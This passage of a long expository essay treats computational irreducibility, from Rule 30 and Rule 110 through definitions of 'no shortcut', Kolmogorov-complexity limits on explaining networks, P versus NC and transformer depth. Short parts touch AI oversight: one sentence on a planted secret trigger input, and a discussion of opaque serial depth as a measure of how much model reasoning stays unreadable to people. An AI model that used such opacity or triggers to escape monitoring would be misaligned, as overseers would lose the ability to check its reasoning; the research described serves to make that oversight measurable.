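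Condrey's proof runs Rule 30 sideways. If we know a cell's new color, its old color and the old color of its right neighbor, the rule leaves only one possible old color for its left neighbor. If the center column stays white forever, the starting colors to the right of the center therefore determine all those to the left. Unless the whole row is white, the left side must then contain black cells at every second place without end, which is impossible in a row with finitely many black cells. A similar argument rules out a column that stays black. The proof depends on the details of Rule 30, because Rule 90 also runs sideways but can keep its center white forever. If Rule 90 starts with one black cell on each side of a white center, the two halves remain mirror images and the center never changes. Condrey's proof doesn't extend to sequences that repeat every two steps or more.

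For the second question, mathematicians can prove an exact half only when the starting row is random. A cell at step t depends on the starting cells up to t places away, and changing the leftmost of these always changes the result, much as changing any bit changes the output of the parity chain. If that starting cell is equally likely to be black or white, so is the cell at step t. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) includes this result and warns that it implies nothing about a start from one black cell.

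### Complicated patterns that do have shortcuts

Some sequences look complicated and never repeat but are still easy to predict, so a picture of Rule 30 can't show that there is no shortcut. The Thue–Morse sequence begins 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1, and its nth term, counting from zero, is the parity of the number of ones in n written in binary. Wolfram gives a cellular automaton that has this sequence as its center column. The parity chain can compute any term from the binary digits of n, using 19 units for the millionth term. The sequence never becomes periodic and contains equal shares of zeros and ones, so for this sequence the answer to the first two prize questions would be yes, and the answer to the third would be no.

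Rule 30 has no very small shortcut of this kind. Two internal states are enough for the parity chain, because the machine only has to remember one bit as it reads. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that a machine that also reads the digits of n from last to first would need at least 8,191 states to produce the center column of Rule 30. This doesn't rule out larger machines or other kinds of shortcuts, and the paper doesn't answer any of the three prize questions.

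Wolfram also describes a less obvious case, the powers of 3 written in base 6. Tripling a number in base 6 replaces each odd digit with 3 and each even digit with 0, then adds 1 if the old digit to its right was 2 or 3, and 2 if it was 4 or 5. The result is never more than 5, so no carry travels any farther. Each new digit depends only on the old digit and its right-hand neighbor, which makes this a cellular automaton with six colors. Its pattern looks irregular, but repeated squaring lets us skip steps. We can get 3¹⁰⁰ with six squarings and two further multiplications instead of 99 multiplications. If we only need a digit near the right-hand end, we can also discard everything to its left at each step, which keeps the numbers short.

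Running a system for longer doesn't settle the matter either. In one four-color automaton that Wolfram found by searching, the center column looks random for 251 steps and then keeps a single color for at least a million more.

### What it could mean to go through every step

People usually call a system irreducible if the only way to find its nth state is to go through all the earlier ones. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, point out that this definition is too strict if taken literally. Rule 135, for example, is Rule 30 with black and white exchanged. A program could start from a single white cell in a black row, apply Rule 135 n times and swap the colors at the end. It would reach the correct row of Rule 30 without producing any of the earlier ones, but it wouldn't be a shortcut, because it still has to apply a rule n times.

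Defining irreducibility by speed alone would leave out whether the intermediate steps can be skipped, which is a separate question. Until the 1990s, people assumed that finding the nth digit of π meant computing all the digits before it. In 1995 Simon Plouffe discovered a way to skip them, but according to Wolfram, the method still takes at least on the order of n operations.

Speed also depends on the machine. Theorists usually measure it on a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on one or more tapes. With one tape, the machine needs on the order of n³ steps to simulate n steps of Rule 30, because it has to keep moving between the old row and the new one. With two tapes, it needs on the order of n². Adding more tapes can save only a limited amount of time, because one tape provably never needs more than about the square of the time that many tapes need.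 For almost any machine, it is also provably possible to build one that is faster by any chosen constant factor, so only the rate at which the time grows with n is a meaningful measure.

The definition also has to concern a single program that works for every n, because the fastest program for any one outcome just prints an answer written into it. A definition based on logical depth, Charles Bennett's term for the time it takes to produce an object from its shortest description, fails for this reason. The color of a single cell is a 0 or a 1, and a tiny program can print either immediately, however hard it may be to find out which is right.

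Zwirn and Delahaye also tried requiring that the shortest description of state n be longer than that of the number n, so that each state in effect records how long the system has been running. They rejected this condition because a row that gains a black cell at each end on every step meets it, even though anyone can write down its nth state immediately.

### Borrowing from the halting problem

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Similar results hold for cellular automata. For instance, no general method can decide whether a starting pattern in John Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, will eventually die out. One could read computational irreducibility as a name for this kind of limit. An advantage of this reading would be that irreducible systems provably exist.

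Undecidability concerns what a system does over unlimited time. The color of a Rule 30 cell at step n is decidable, since anyone can find it by running the rule for n steps. The question of halting doesn't arise for a neural network's forward pass, because the pass always ends after the last layer.

A version with a time limit is more relevant. Krumm and Müller (2021) summarize one by the physicist Seth Lloyd in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*. Suppose a predictor always finds a program's yes-or-no answer before the program does. We could then write a program that gives its own code to the predictor, waits for the prediction and answers the opposite. The predictor would be wrong about this program, so no such predictor exists.

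So every predictor fails on some program, but the proof constructs that program specifically to make the predictor fail. Lloyd accepts that someone might always be able to predict certain programs, and might sometimes be able to predict any program. Zwirn and Delahaye prove a similar result about universal Turing machines, which can run the program of any other Turing machine. No method can speed up such a machine by more than a factor of about (log n)² on everything it runs. This limit still allows huge shortcuts for particular programs, and it doesn't settle whether Rule 30 is one of them.

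### A definition based on the path

Zwirn and Delahaye's own definition allows a program to depart a little from the system's path. Zwirn (2013) revised it in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*. In the revised version, f(n) is the nth state of the system, or the value at n of any function of whole numbers. An enumerating machine for f writes down f(1), f(2) and so on, in order, until it reaches f(n). T*(n) is the time the fastest possible program needs to compute f(n).

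A program M approximates an enumerating machine if there is a second program P, which we can call the decoder, such that:

- given n, M writes down intermediate results r₁, r₂, …, rₙ in that order;
- P can turn each rᵢ into f(i) in F(i) steps;
- F(n) grows no faster than T*(n)/n.

The function f is strongly irreducible if every program that computes it runs such an approximation for every n and then decodes the last result. Zwirn also defines a weaker version that requires this only for infinitely many n. It covers, for example, functions that are hard to compute for odd n but equal 1 for every even n.

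The limit on F prevents the decoder from computing the row itself. If the fastest program for Rule 30 takes on the order of n² steps, the decoder can take on the order of n steps per row. That is enough to correct every cell in the row, as the program that uses Rule 135 needs to do, but far too few to compute the row from scratch. The 2011 version required F to grow strictly more slowly than this limit. Zwirn explains in a later paper that this can't work for a rule like Rule 30, because a row has about 2n cells and the decoder wouldn't have time to write it down.

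Zwirn proves from this definition that if f is strongly irreducible, no program can compute it faster than the best enumerating machine by more than a constant factor. By definition, any program that computes f passes through results that the decoder can turn into f(1), f(2) and so on. We can turn the program into an enumerating machine by pausing it at each of these results, running the decoder and writing down the answer. For Rule 30, decoding would add on the order of 1 + 2 + … + n steps, or about n²/2. This is at most the same order as the original computation, so the modified program is about as fast as the original. Since the modified program can't be faster than the best enumerating machine, the original can't be much faster either.

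So if every program that computes a system's result must follow the system's path, every such program must also take at least as long as a step-by-step run. This makes Wolfram's intuition precise but doesn't show that any system fits it. *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) describes the existence of computationally irreducible functions in this sense as an open mathematical problem. The theorem also assumes that a fastest program exists, but Manuel Blum constructed artificial problems for which every program can be replaced by a much faster one.

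Intuition is an unreliable guide to which computations are irreducible. Zwirn and Delahaye's 2011 list of candidates for irreducibility included 2ⁿ in base 10, n! and the nth prime number, along with Rules 30 and 110. But squaring 2⁵⁰ gives 2¹⁰⁰ without computing the 49 powers in between. Zwirn made the same point about powers of 3 in 2013, and added that a machine can multiply the factors of n! in any order. Mathematicians have also known since the nineteenth century how to count primes without listing them all.

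### Must a predictor contain a copy?

Krumm and Müller came to the subject through free will. Wolfram had suggested that human will seems free because nobody can shortcut the computation in a brain. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected that a will that only appears free may not be free. Krumm and Müller agree that speed is irrelevant and illustrate this with a cook called John, who makes an omelette with maple syrup one morning because he remembers his late Canadian wife. Suppose researchers scanned John and his apartment the night before and left a computer in a safe to simulate them. Whether the computer finishes before or after breakfast seems irrelevant to whether John chose freely. Krumm and Müller think it matters more whether the simulation had to contain something corresponding to his memory of his wife.

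They say that a process has computational sourcehood if any successful prediction of its outputs must typically involve a step-by-step copy of everything relevant in the process, no matter how slowly the predictor runs. They conjecture that this is common, and more exactly that every universal machine reproduces the outputs of most programs by simulating them step by step.

The conjecture concerns general-purpose predictors. It doesn't conflict with the twin networks of He and colleagues, because the feed-forward twin was designed to match a single target, whereas a universal machine must handle any program it receives.

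For the universal machines in textbooks, the conjecture is correct. Such a machine keeps a coded record of the simulated program's state and updates it one step at a time. If C_T(x, t) is the state of program T after t steps on input x, and C_U is the state of the universal machine U, then there is a simple decoding function φ such that

C_T(x, t) = φ(C_U(τ(t)))

where τ(t) is the moment at which U finishes simulating step t. The difficulty is to define "simple" in a way that works for every universal machine, including ones that someone has built to be awkward.

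The conjecture can't cover every program, but some exceptions are harmless. For example, a program might compute an enormous prime number, ignore it and output nothing, and a universal machine could recognize this program and skip the work. The more serious problem is that a decoder may do the simulating itself. Krumm and Müller imagine a clock, a machine that only keeps its input and counts steps. A decoder could read the input and the count t, run program T for t steps and report its state. By the formula above, the clock would then simulate every program. Requiring the decoder to work quickly doesn't help, because a clock that makes one mark per step leaves a record of length t, so even a decoder limited to time proportional to the length of what it reads has time for t steps.

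A test that requires a simple decoder accepts the clock but can reject a genuine simulator. For example, one machine simulates programs step by step but encrypts its record of their memory, apart from the one or two cells it is using. No simple decoder could read the steps, so the machine fails the test.

Krumm and Müller finally propose requiring the decoder to preserve structure, so that similar program states correspond to similar machine states. This excludes the clock, at least under the most obvious measure of similarity, because two program states that differ in one bit may correspond to very different clock readings. But they don't have a satisfactory general definition of "similar". The conjecture remains unsettled, and even their argument about encryption is informal.

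### Objections to the general claim

In *Is the Universe a Computer?* (2002), a review of *A New Kind of Science*, the physicist Steven Weinberg complained that Wolfram had not stated the Principle of Computational Equivalence in a form that anyone could prove. The principle applies to complex behavior, and without an independent definition of "complex" it might be true only by definition. Wolfram partly concedes this in the book, where he describes the principle as in part a law of nature, in part an abstract fact and in part a definition. He also treats new proofs of universality as evidence for it. In 2007 he offered a prize for settling whether a very small Turing machine was universal, and within about four months someone proved that it was. Such proofs give the principle some support, but a few examples can't establish a claim about almost all processes, and nobody has shown that Rule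 30 itself is universal.

Logic also raises a difficulty. In the 1950s Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently constructed problems that no program can solve but that are strictly easier than the halting problem, so there are levels of sophistication between the simple and the universal. Wolfram answers in the book that the known examples are contrived and rely on universal computation internally. That may be a fair defense, since the principle includes the word "almost", but it assumes that contrived cases are rare.

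Irreducibility doesn't follow from the principle, even if we grant it. A universal system can perform any computation from a suitable starting state, but Wolfram notes in the prize announcement that we can't infer from this what it will do from one particular starting state, or how long a result will take. Rule 110 is universal, yet an all-white row stays white under it forever. Equally sophisticated systems can also differ in speed. One-tape and two-tape Turing machines can compute the same things, but checking whether a text of length n reads the same backward takes on the order of n² steps with one tape and n steps with two. So a predictor could be faster than the system it predicts without being more sophisticated.

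Irreducibility may also depend on how we write a problem down. Zwirn's 2013 paper describes work by Reisinger and colleagues, who took a game with a shortcut and rewrote it in an equivalent form that appeared to have none. A system that looks irreducible could therefore be equivalent to one with a shortcut, although nobody has shown this for Rule 30. The philosopher Hamed Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that even genuine irreducibility wouldn't guarantee unpredictability.

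Wolfram acknowledges that he only suspects Rule 30 to be irreducible, and argues that proofs of this kind are extremely hard to find. Proving that a shortcut exists only requires producing one and showing that it works, but proving that none exists requires ruling out every possible program. Almost all proven explicit lower bounds are weak, and many establish only that a program must read its input, which for the nth cell of Rule 30 is about log n digits. This difficulty is a good reason not to count the missing proof against Wolfram. It also means that anyone who claims that a particular system has no shortcut, whether it is Rule 30 or a trained network, is usually relying on people's failure to find one.

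## What "no shortcut" can mean for a finite network

The definitions so far concern processes that can run for any number of steps, and they compare how the computation needed for an answer grows with that number. A trained network has a fixed number of weights and a maximum input length, so it has a finite number of possible inputs. Someone with enough storage could run it once on each input and keep the answers.

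### Storing every answer

A network that takes 20 bits and returns one has 1,048,576 possible inputs, so a table of its answers fits in 128 kilobytes. A program can look up any answer by following 20 yes-or-no branches, one for each input bit, however complicated the network is.

Every finite function has a table like this, so the claim that a network has no shortcut is false unless the claim limits the shortcut's size. For 1,024 input bits, the table has 2¹⁰²⁴ entries (about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸), far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Filling in the table would take a separate run of the network for each entry.

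It is less obvious where to set the limit. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure how many steps a network must take one after another. They count only circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of weights, meaning at most some fixed power of it. This excludes lookup tables for a family of ever larger networks, but it excludes nothing for a single network, because any size is below some power of the number of weights. The table for 1,024 bits, for instance, has fewer entries than the 25th power of the number of weights in Kimi K3. A claim about a single network therefore needs specific figures, such as that no program shorter than a gigabyte can compute its outputs in fewer than a billion operations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that experts may also have to judge which circuits are reasonable.

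Smaller tables can speed up part of a computation. Under Rule 30 or Rule 110, a cell's color ten steps from now depends on 21 cells, so a table of 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) entries lets a program advance ten steps at a time. A table for advancing 1,000 steps at a time would need 2²⁰⁰¹ entries. The constant-factor speed-ups of Turing machines mentioned earlier use the same trick. In the version Zwirn gives, for any machine that takes T(n) steps and any positive number ε, another machine can do the same computation in only εT(n) + n steps. The faster machine packs many symbols into one, so it needs a much larger table of rules. Theorists can ignore such gains when they study growth rates, but a single network has no growth rate, so a tenfold speed-up matters.

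### Short programs and quick programs

A program's length is a poor guide to how long it runs. Rule 30 fits in one line of code, but every known way of finding the value of a cell far down its center column takes a lot of computation. A huge table filled in by coin tosses is the opposite case, since any entry can be looked up quickly.

Almost no such table has a short description. At most 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 programs have k bits or fewer, while a table of N one-bit entries can be filled in 2ᴺ ways, so fewer than one table in a thousand has a program even 11 bits shorter than the table itself. Trained networks are very unusual in this respect. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights are a tiny description compared with a table of its answers. It is an open question whether a description much shorter than the weights exists.

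Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, tries to derive a limit on explanation from description length. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates the network's function f. The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function on every input. The paper's Complexity Gap Theorem states that if

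K(g) < K(f) − c

then g and f differ on at least one input, where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language. The proof is short. If g agreed with f on every input, they would be the same function. The shortest program for g would then also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

The parity chain shows how little the theorem rules out. For 1,024 bits the chain has 1,023 units, and a list of all their weights would be much longer than "output 1 when the number of ones is odd", which is right for every input. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares an explanation with the shortest program for the same function. A network's description may be far longer than that program. Adding a thousand idle neurons lengthens the description but leaves K(f), the length of the shortest program, unchanged. No general method can compute K, so we usually can't tell how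 much of a trained network's length is necessary.

Now suppose someone alters the chain so that it gives the wrong answer for one randomly chosen string of 1,024 bits. Any exact program has to specify that string, which adds about 1,000 bits to its length. The description "it computes parity" is now too short to be exact, and the theorem correctly implies that it fails on some input. It fails on only one input out of 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, though that input could matter a great deal if someone planted it as a secret trigger. The theorem doesn't show which input is wrong or how serious the error is.

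The theorem also has no bearing on running time or how a network works inside. The 30 parity networks that He and colleagues trained have different internal arrangements, but K is the same for all of them because they compute the same function.

Rao's stronger claim, that any explanation noticeably shorter than a random table must be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs, is false. An explanation that stores nine-tenths of the table and answers 0 for everything else would be wrong on only about 5% of the inputs. Rao's counting argument does work for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length.

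A newer result takes the task into account as well as the network. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, consider explanations that are completely faithful, meaning that a program could use the explanation to compute the AI's output probabilities for any input, as precisely as anyone likes. They prove that, apart from small terms,

length of the explanation + prediction error ≥ complexity of the right answers

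Prediction error is the average number of bits needed to identify the right answer, given the AI's probabilities. The right-hand side is the average length of the shortest program that turns an input into its right answer. The inequality makes sense because the explanation and the correction together amount to such a program, so they can't be shorter than the shortest one. Suzuki and Wang conclude that an AI that performs well in a complex environment has no explanation that is both short and completely faithful. They recommend explaining only the parts of its behavior that matter for the application.

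For text, the inequality is weaker than this conclusion suggests. A program can always produce an answer by printing it, so the right-hand side is never much larger than the answer's length. An answer of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 takes at most about 8,600 bits, the size of a long paragraph. The inequality therefore can't show that a faithful explanation must be longer than that. It can require a longer explanation when the outputs are larger, as with images.

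Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues for the much stronger conclusion that no complete set of readable rules for a language model exists. Cheng reasons that such a set would be an expert system, like the programs of hand-written if-then rules that engineers built in the 1980s, and that expert systems turned out to be weaker than language models. But this history shows only that the rules people managed to write were weaker. And even if nobody could explain a whole model, some of its valuable abilities might still follow a simple rule.

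### Work and depth

A program that computes parity has to read every bit. If it skipped one, flipping that bit would change the correct answer but not the program's output. Combining 1,024 bits two at a time takes at least 1,023 operations, because each operation reduces the number of values left to combine by at most one. The chain uses 6 × 1,023 = 6,138 operations, so any circuit of two-input operations needs at least a sixth as many.

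The number of steps that must run in sequence can shrink much more. We can pair up the bits, rather than feed them in one by one, and use 512 units to compute the parity of every pair at once. Another 256 units combine those results in pairs, then 128, and so on until a single unit gives the answer. This tree has 1,023 units, the same as the chain, but only 10 levels. With enough processors, computing the answer takes only as long as running 10 units in sequence.

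The tree works because the parity of a string depends only on the parities of its two halves. A similar trick works for any machine with a small number of internal states. In the parity chain, each new bit is an instruction to keep or flip the running value, and we can combine two instructions into one without knowing that value. Two flips, for example, leave it unchanged. For a machine with s states, an instruction is a list of s entries that gives the next state for each current one. We can combine these lists in pairs, just as we combined the bits.

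For a cellular automaton, the state is the whole row. A row of 1,000 cells has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, so a lookup table with an entry for each would also be impossible to build. Rule 90 avoids this problem because it only adds cell values, but nobody knows a comparable way to avoid it for Rule 30 or Rule 110.

| Computation | Description | Work for one answer | Steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
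| Parity of 1,024 bits, as a chain | a few lines | 6,138 operations | 1,023 units |
| Parity of 1,024 bits, as a tree | a few lines | 6,138 operations | 10 levels of units |
| Random table for 1,024 bits | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ bits | about 1,024 branchings | about 1,024 branchings |
| Rule 30's center cell at step 1,024, run directly | one line | about 525,000 cell updates | 1,024 steps |

### Problems that extra processors may not speed up

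Computer scientists use two classes of problems, P and NC, to study which computations allow a gain like the tree's. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in time at most a fixed power of the input length. NC contains those that polynomial-size circuits can solve with depth at most a fixed power of the logarithm of the input length. For a million-bit input, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, so a depth of (log n)² is about 400 steps.

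Parity is in NC because its tree has a depth of log n. *P completeness*, a note in Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science*, lists other problems in NC, including multiplication, division, solving systems of linear equations and predicting automata that only add. Wolfram strongly suspects that predicting Rule 30 and Rule 110 is not in NC, but acknowledges that nobody knows how to prove it. Nobody has proved that any problem in P lies outside NC.

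Theorists can at least identify the problems in P that are most likely to be outside NC. A problem in P is P-complete if a fast parallel procedure can translate every other problem in P into it. If a single P-complete problem turned out to be in NC, all of P would be in NC too. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a given circuit of logic gates from the values on its input wires. Evaluating the gates in order is easy, but no one knows a general way to skip ahead.

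Running an arbitrary neural network is at least as hard as evaluating an arbitrary Boolean circuit. The neuron max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) from the parity unit acts as an AND gate, and 1 − x acts as a NOT gate, so we can build any circuit out of neurons. If P and NC differ, no general method can find the output of every network on every input, however deep the network, in a small number of parallel steps. A particular trained network could still have a shortcut of its own.

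Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, proved that predicting t steps of Rule 110 is also P-complete. Matthew Cook's earlier proof that the rule is universal wasn't enough. As *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) explains, Cook's construction relied on a chain of simulations, one of them exponentially slow, so a computation of a few hundred steps could have taken an astronomical number of steps of Rule 110. Neary and Woods found a construction with only a polynomial slowdown, so Rule 110 can carry out any computation in P in a polynomial number of steps.

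This result is the nearest thing to a theorem about irreducibility for one of Wolfram's simple rules, but it is weaker than irreducibility in several ways. It depends on the assumption that P and NC are different. It covers the problem of predicting arbitrary starting rows, and does not establish that any particular row is hard to predict. It also rules out only the most extreme speed-ups. A method that predicted t steps in about √t parallel steps would be compatible with P-completeness, even though it would take around 1,000 steps instead of a million.

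Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) therefore go too far in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* when they write that Rule 110 requires simulating each step in sequence "without shortcuts". The table that advances ten steps at a time is a modest counterexample. The case for such a claim is even weaker for Rule 30, because nobody has shown that predicting it is P-complete.

### Layers and tokens

The language models described earlier are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. A longer input gives each layer more to compute but doesn't add layers. A single forward pass can therefore do a lot of work in parallel but only a limited amount in sequence.

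Theorists have begun to make this precise. In 2020 Michael Hahn proved that a simplified transformer, whose attention selects one token instead of averaging over many, can't compute parity for strings of every length. By 2024 others had studied more realistic transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision. Liu and colleagues report that these can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. The circuits that solve such problems have constant depth and a size that grows polynomially with the input, and each gate can take any number of inputs and test whether most of them are 1.

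Parity does belong to TC⁰. If s is the number of ones in the input, a single layer of neurons can compute parity as

s − 2·max(0, s − 1) + 2·max(0, s − 2) − 2·max(0, s − 3) + …

For two bits, this is the parity unit from the first section. For 1,024 bits, a single layer replaces the chain of 1,023 units but requires much more computation. It has 1,024 neurons, each connected to every bit, which makes about a million connections, whereas the chain used 6,138 operations.

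It would be misleading to call this one step, since each neuron has to add up 1,024 numbers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing only operations with one or two inputs, so that a sum of n numbers counts as a tree of log₂ n levels. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with about 27 billion weights, they get an upper bound of

11,322 + 20·log₂ T

steps in sequence for a text of T tokens. At the model's maximum length of about 131,000 tokens, this comes to 11,662. By the estimate used earlier, the model performs about 54 billion operations per token, so on average it does several million at once. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the bound. For a newer model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, the bound is 21,235 at 256,000 tokens, according to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026).

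These figures are upper bounds because a shallower circuit might give the same outputs. They still limit what a single pass can do. If predicting 20,000 steps of Rule 110 takes at least 20,000 of these operations in sequence, no choice of weights would let Gemma 3 27B do it in one pass.

The model can carry out more steps in sequence by writing text, since each token it picks becomes part of the input to the next pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, in a transformer, this is the only way for results from later layers to get back to earlier ones. A model that can't compute the parity of a long string in one pass can write down the running parity after each bit, so that each pass only has to do what one unit of the parity chain does. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, so a 500-token answer takes it through 46,500 layers in sequence. But each token passes on only about 17 bits, because it is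 chosen from 160,000 possibilities.

This is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind care about depth. If long sequential reasoning has to go through the text, people can read at least part of it. They call the longest sequence of steps between readable points the opaque serial depth, and *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a way to decide which points count as readable. The researchers also caution that a readable intermediate value is a snapshot of a computation and does not explain the algorithm.

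Liu and colleagues argue that many tasks people want AI to do are inherently serial, meaning they lie outside NC. They cite experiments in which models that reasoned at greater length did better on mathematics problems than models that spent the same number of tokens on many short attempts and took a majority vote. In another experiment, a network with 8 layers of 256 neurons controlled a simulated humanoid robot better than one with 4 layers of 4,096. These results fit the hypothesis, but they could also reflect which networks are easier to train. The theoretical argument also has a gap, because it compares school mathematics problems to the circuit value problem, which is hard to parallelize when circuits become arbitrarily deep, while a problem with five steps may fit easily into a single pass. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a problem can be serial in general while most of the cases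 people meet are not, and that a parallel method may give good enough approximate answers.

Liu and colleagues' own theorem about diffusion models shows that a long computation may need less depth than it seems to. A diffusion model starts from random noise and improves its whole output over many rounds. DiffusionGemma, a language model of this type, runs for up to 48 rounds, and its opaque serial depth is roughly 48 times greater if we count the rounds between input and output as unreadable. Yet by the theorem, if each round uses a network in TC⁰, any problem that the model solves reliably is also in TC⁰, even with unlimited rounds. The theorem assumes that the network is well trained and that the complexity of the output doesn't grow. In such cases, a circuit of fixed depth could replace any number of rounds, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that this circuit is easy to find.

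### Proofs, conjectures and the results of 2026

Some computations provably have no large shortcut. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, implies for example that some problems take a program on the order of n³ steps or less, but that no program can solve them in n² steps. The proof adds a time limit to Lloyd's argument about predictors. A program D reads the text of another program, runs it on that same text for up to n² steps and then answers the opposite, so no program that finishes in n² steps can agree with D on every input. Keeping track of the other program takes D somewhat more than n² steps, but fewer than n³. (The full proof also has to deal with constant factors.)

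The theorem also rules out one kind of shortcut for Rule 110. Rule 90's digit test finds a cell at step t in a time that depends on the number of digits in t. For Rule 110, no general method can be that fast at answering questions such as whether a given pattern will appear within t steps, because it would let us predict programs that run for exponentially long far faster than the hierarchy theorem allows. This is proven without assuming that P and NC are different. But the theorem doesn't rule out a general method that takes √t steps, or much faster methods for particular starting rows.

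The claims about depth rest on conjectures. Liu and colleagues write that transformers are "provably incapable" of solving general cases of certain tasks, and their proof depends on the assumption that P contains problems outside NC. For a single forward pass, they need only the weaker claim that some problems in P lie outside TC⁰, which also has no known proof.

AI systems proved several major results about the limits of computation in late 2026, but none appears to have settled these questions. In November, models at Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. (NP contains the problems whose solutions a program can check quickly.) *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the result, which concerns the permanent, a number calculated from an n-by-n grid like the determinant but without the minus signs. Polynomial-size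 circuits that add and multiply can compute the determinant but not the permanent. Anthropic's lower bound on circuit size for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial, though much more slowly than the roughly 2ⁿ operations of the best known method.

This result concerns total work. An older theorem shows that every polynomial-size circuit in this algebraic setting has a shallow equivalent, so the new proof doesn't separate deep computations from shallow ones. It also doesn't settle P versus NP, which *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 2026) described as unsolved on November 28. No proof that P differs from NC seems to have appeared by early December.

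Another proof concerns the multiplication of matrices (grids of numbers), which takes up most of a forward pass. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the school method takes about n³ multiplications, and since the 1960s mathematicians have looked for the smallest possible exponent. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that OpenAI's AI proved it is exactly 9/4. For n = 1,024, n³ is about 1.07 billion and n^(9/4) is about 5.9 million, although the omitted constant factors could cancel much of the gain. The lower bound applies to methods that work for any two matrices, but a trained network's weights are fixed, and someone might predict its output without doing the multiplications at all.

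Expert opinion turned out to be a poor guide to such limits. Aaronson often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that the exponent was 2, so multiplication needs more work than they expected. Experts may have made the opposite mistake about another conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true, where trying every combination of n true-or-false variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. Many theorists believed that every method must take exponentially long, and they used this conjecture to argue that other problems had no good shortcut. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its AI systems had disproved the hypothesis, and released the argument along with a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A disproof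 wouldn't make P equal to NP, but the announcement is a reason for some caution about P ≠ NC, which also rests largely on people's failure to find a faster method.

Even a proof that P and NC differ would concern inputs of unlimited length, so it wouldn't settle whether one particular network has a shortcut. That question has a definite answer once someone sets limits on the shortcut's size and running time. In principle, a computer could find the answer by listing every program within those limits and comparing each with the network on every input. With 1,024 input bits, checking a single correct candidate this way would take 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ comparisons. A person who understood how the network worked might be able to prove the match without trying every input, as we can for the parity chain.

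## What stays predictable in an irreducible system

The shortcuts considered so far had to give exact answers, such as the color of one cell or a network's output for every input, but people often need less. A forecaster who says that tomorrow's high will be 14 degrees makes a useful prediction even if the thermometer reads 14.5. A system could therefore be irreducible in its exact, step-by-step behavior and still be predictable in the respects that matter.

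### How good a prediction has to be

The philosopher Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, turns this point into a dilemma for anyone who infers unpredictability from irreducibility. If a prediction has to be exact, in every case and however far ahead, irreducibility rules out prediction, but so does ordinary measurement error, and nearly everything in nature counts as unpredictable. If a prediction only has to be as good as the successful ones in science, irreducibility does not guarantee unpredictability, because none of its definitions excludes a quick method that is nearly right, right in most cases, or right for a limited time.

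Limited times matter because definitions based on speed compare growth rates, and a growth rate only decides which method wins in the long run. Tabatabaei Ghomi illustrates this with a colony that starts from one bacterium, in which every bacterium divides in two each generation and none dies. Three algorithms find the number after n generations:

- Algorithm A adds the new bacteria one at a time, which takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 additions.
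- Algorithm B doubles the total once per generation, which takes n operations.
- Algorithm C calculates 2ⁿ by repeated squaring, which takes on the order of log n operations.

For 20 generations, A needs 1,048,575 additions, B needs 20 doublings and C needs five multiplications. If A and B were the only methods, B would be irreducible by Zwirn's definition, since it would be the fastest method and A also goes through every generation. But suppose another method, B′, does the same doubling as B with extra operations. Their operation counts grow at the same rate, so they are equivalent under the definition, yet B always finishes first and can predict what B′ will output. If B′ used 100 operations per generation, even A would beat it through the ninth generation, where A would need 511 operations and B′ 900. A would fall behind at the tenth, where it would need 1,023 operations and B′ 1,000.

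This example shows less than it may seem to, because few people would say that running the same method without the waste predicts B′. The stronger part of the argument concerns accuracy. Some researchers connect irreducibility with NP-hard problems, for which nobody has a reliably fast exact method. One such problem is seating wedding guests so that friends share a table and enemies don't. Exact answers can become impractical to compute even for fairly small problems, so the difficulty doesn't appear only in the long run. But fast methods can find good, though not necessarily perfect, seating plans, and Tabatabaei Ghomi cites an experiment in which an amoeba found decent routes for a traveling salesman.

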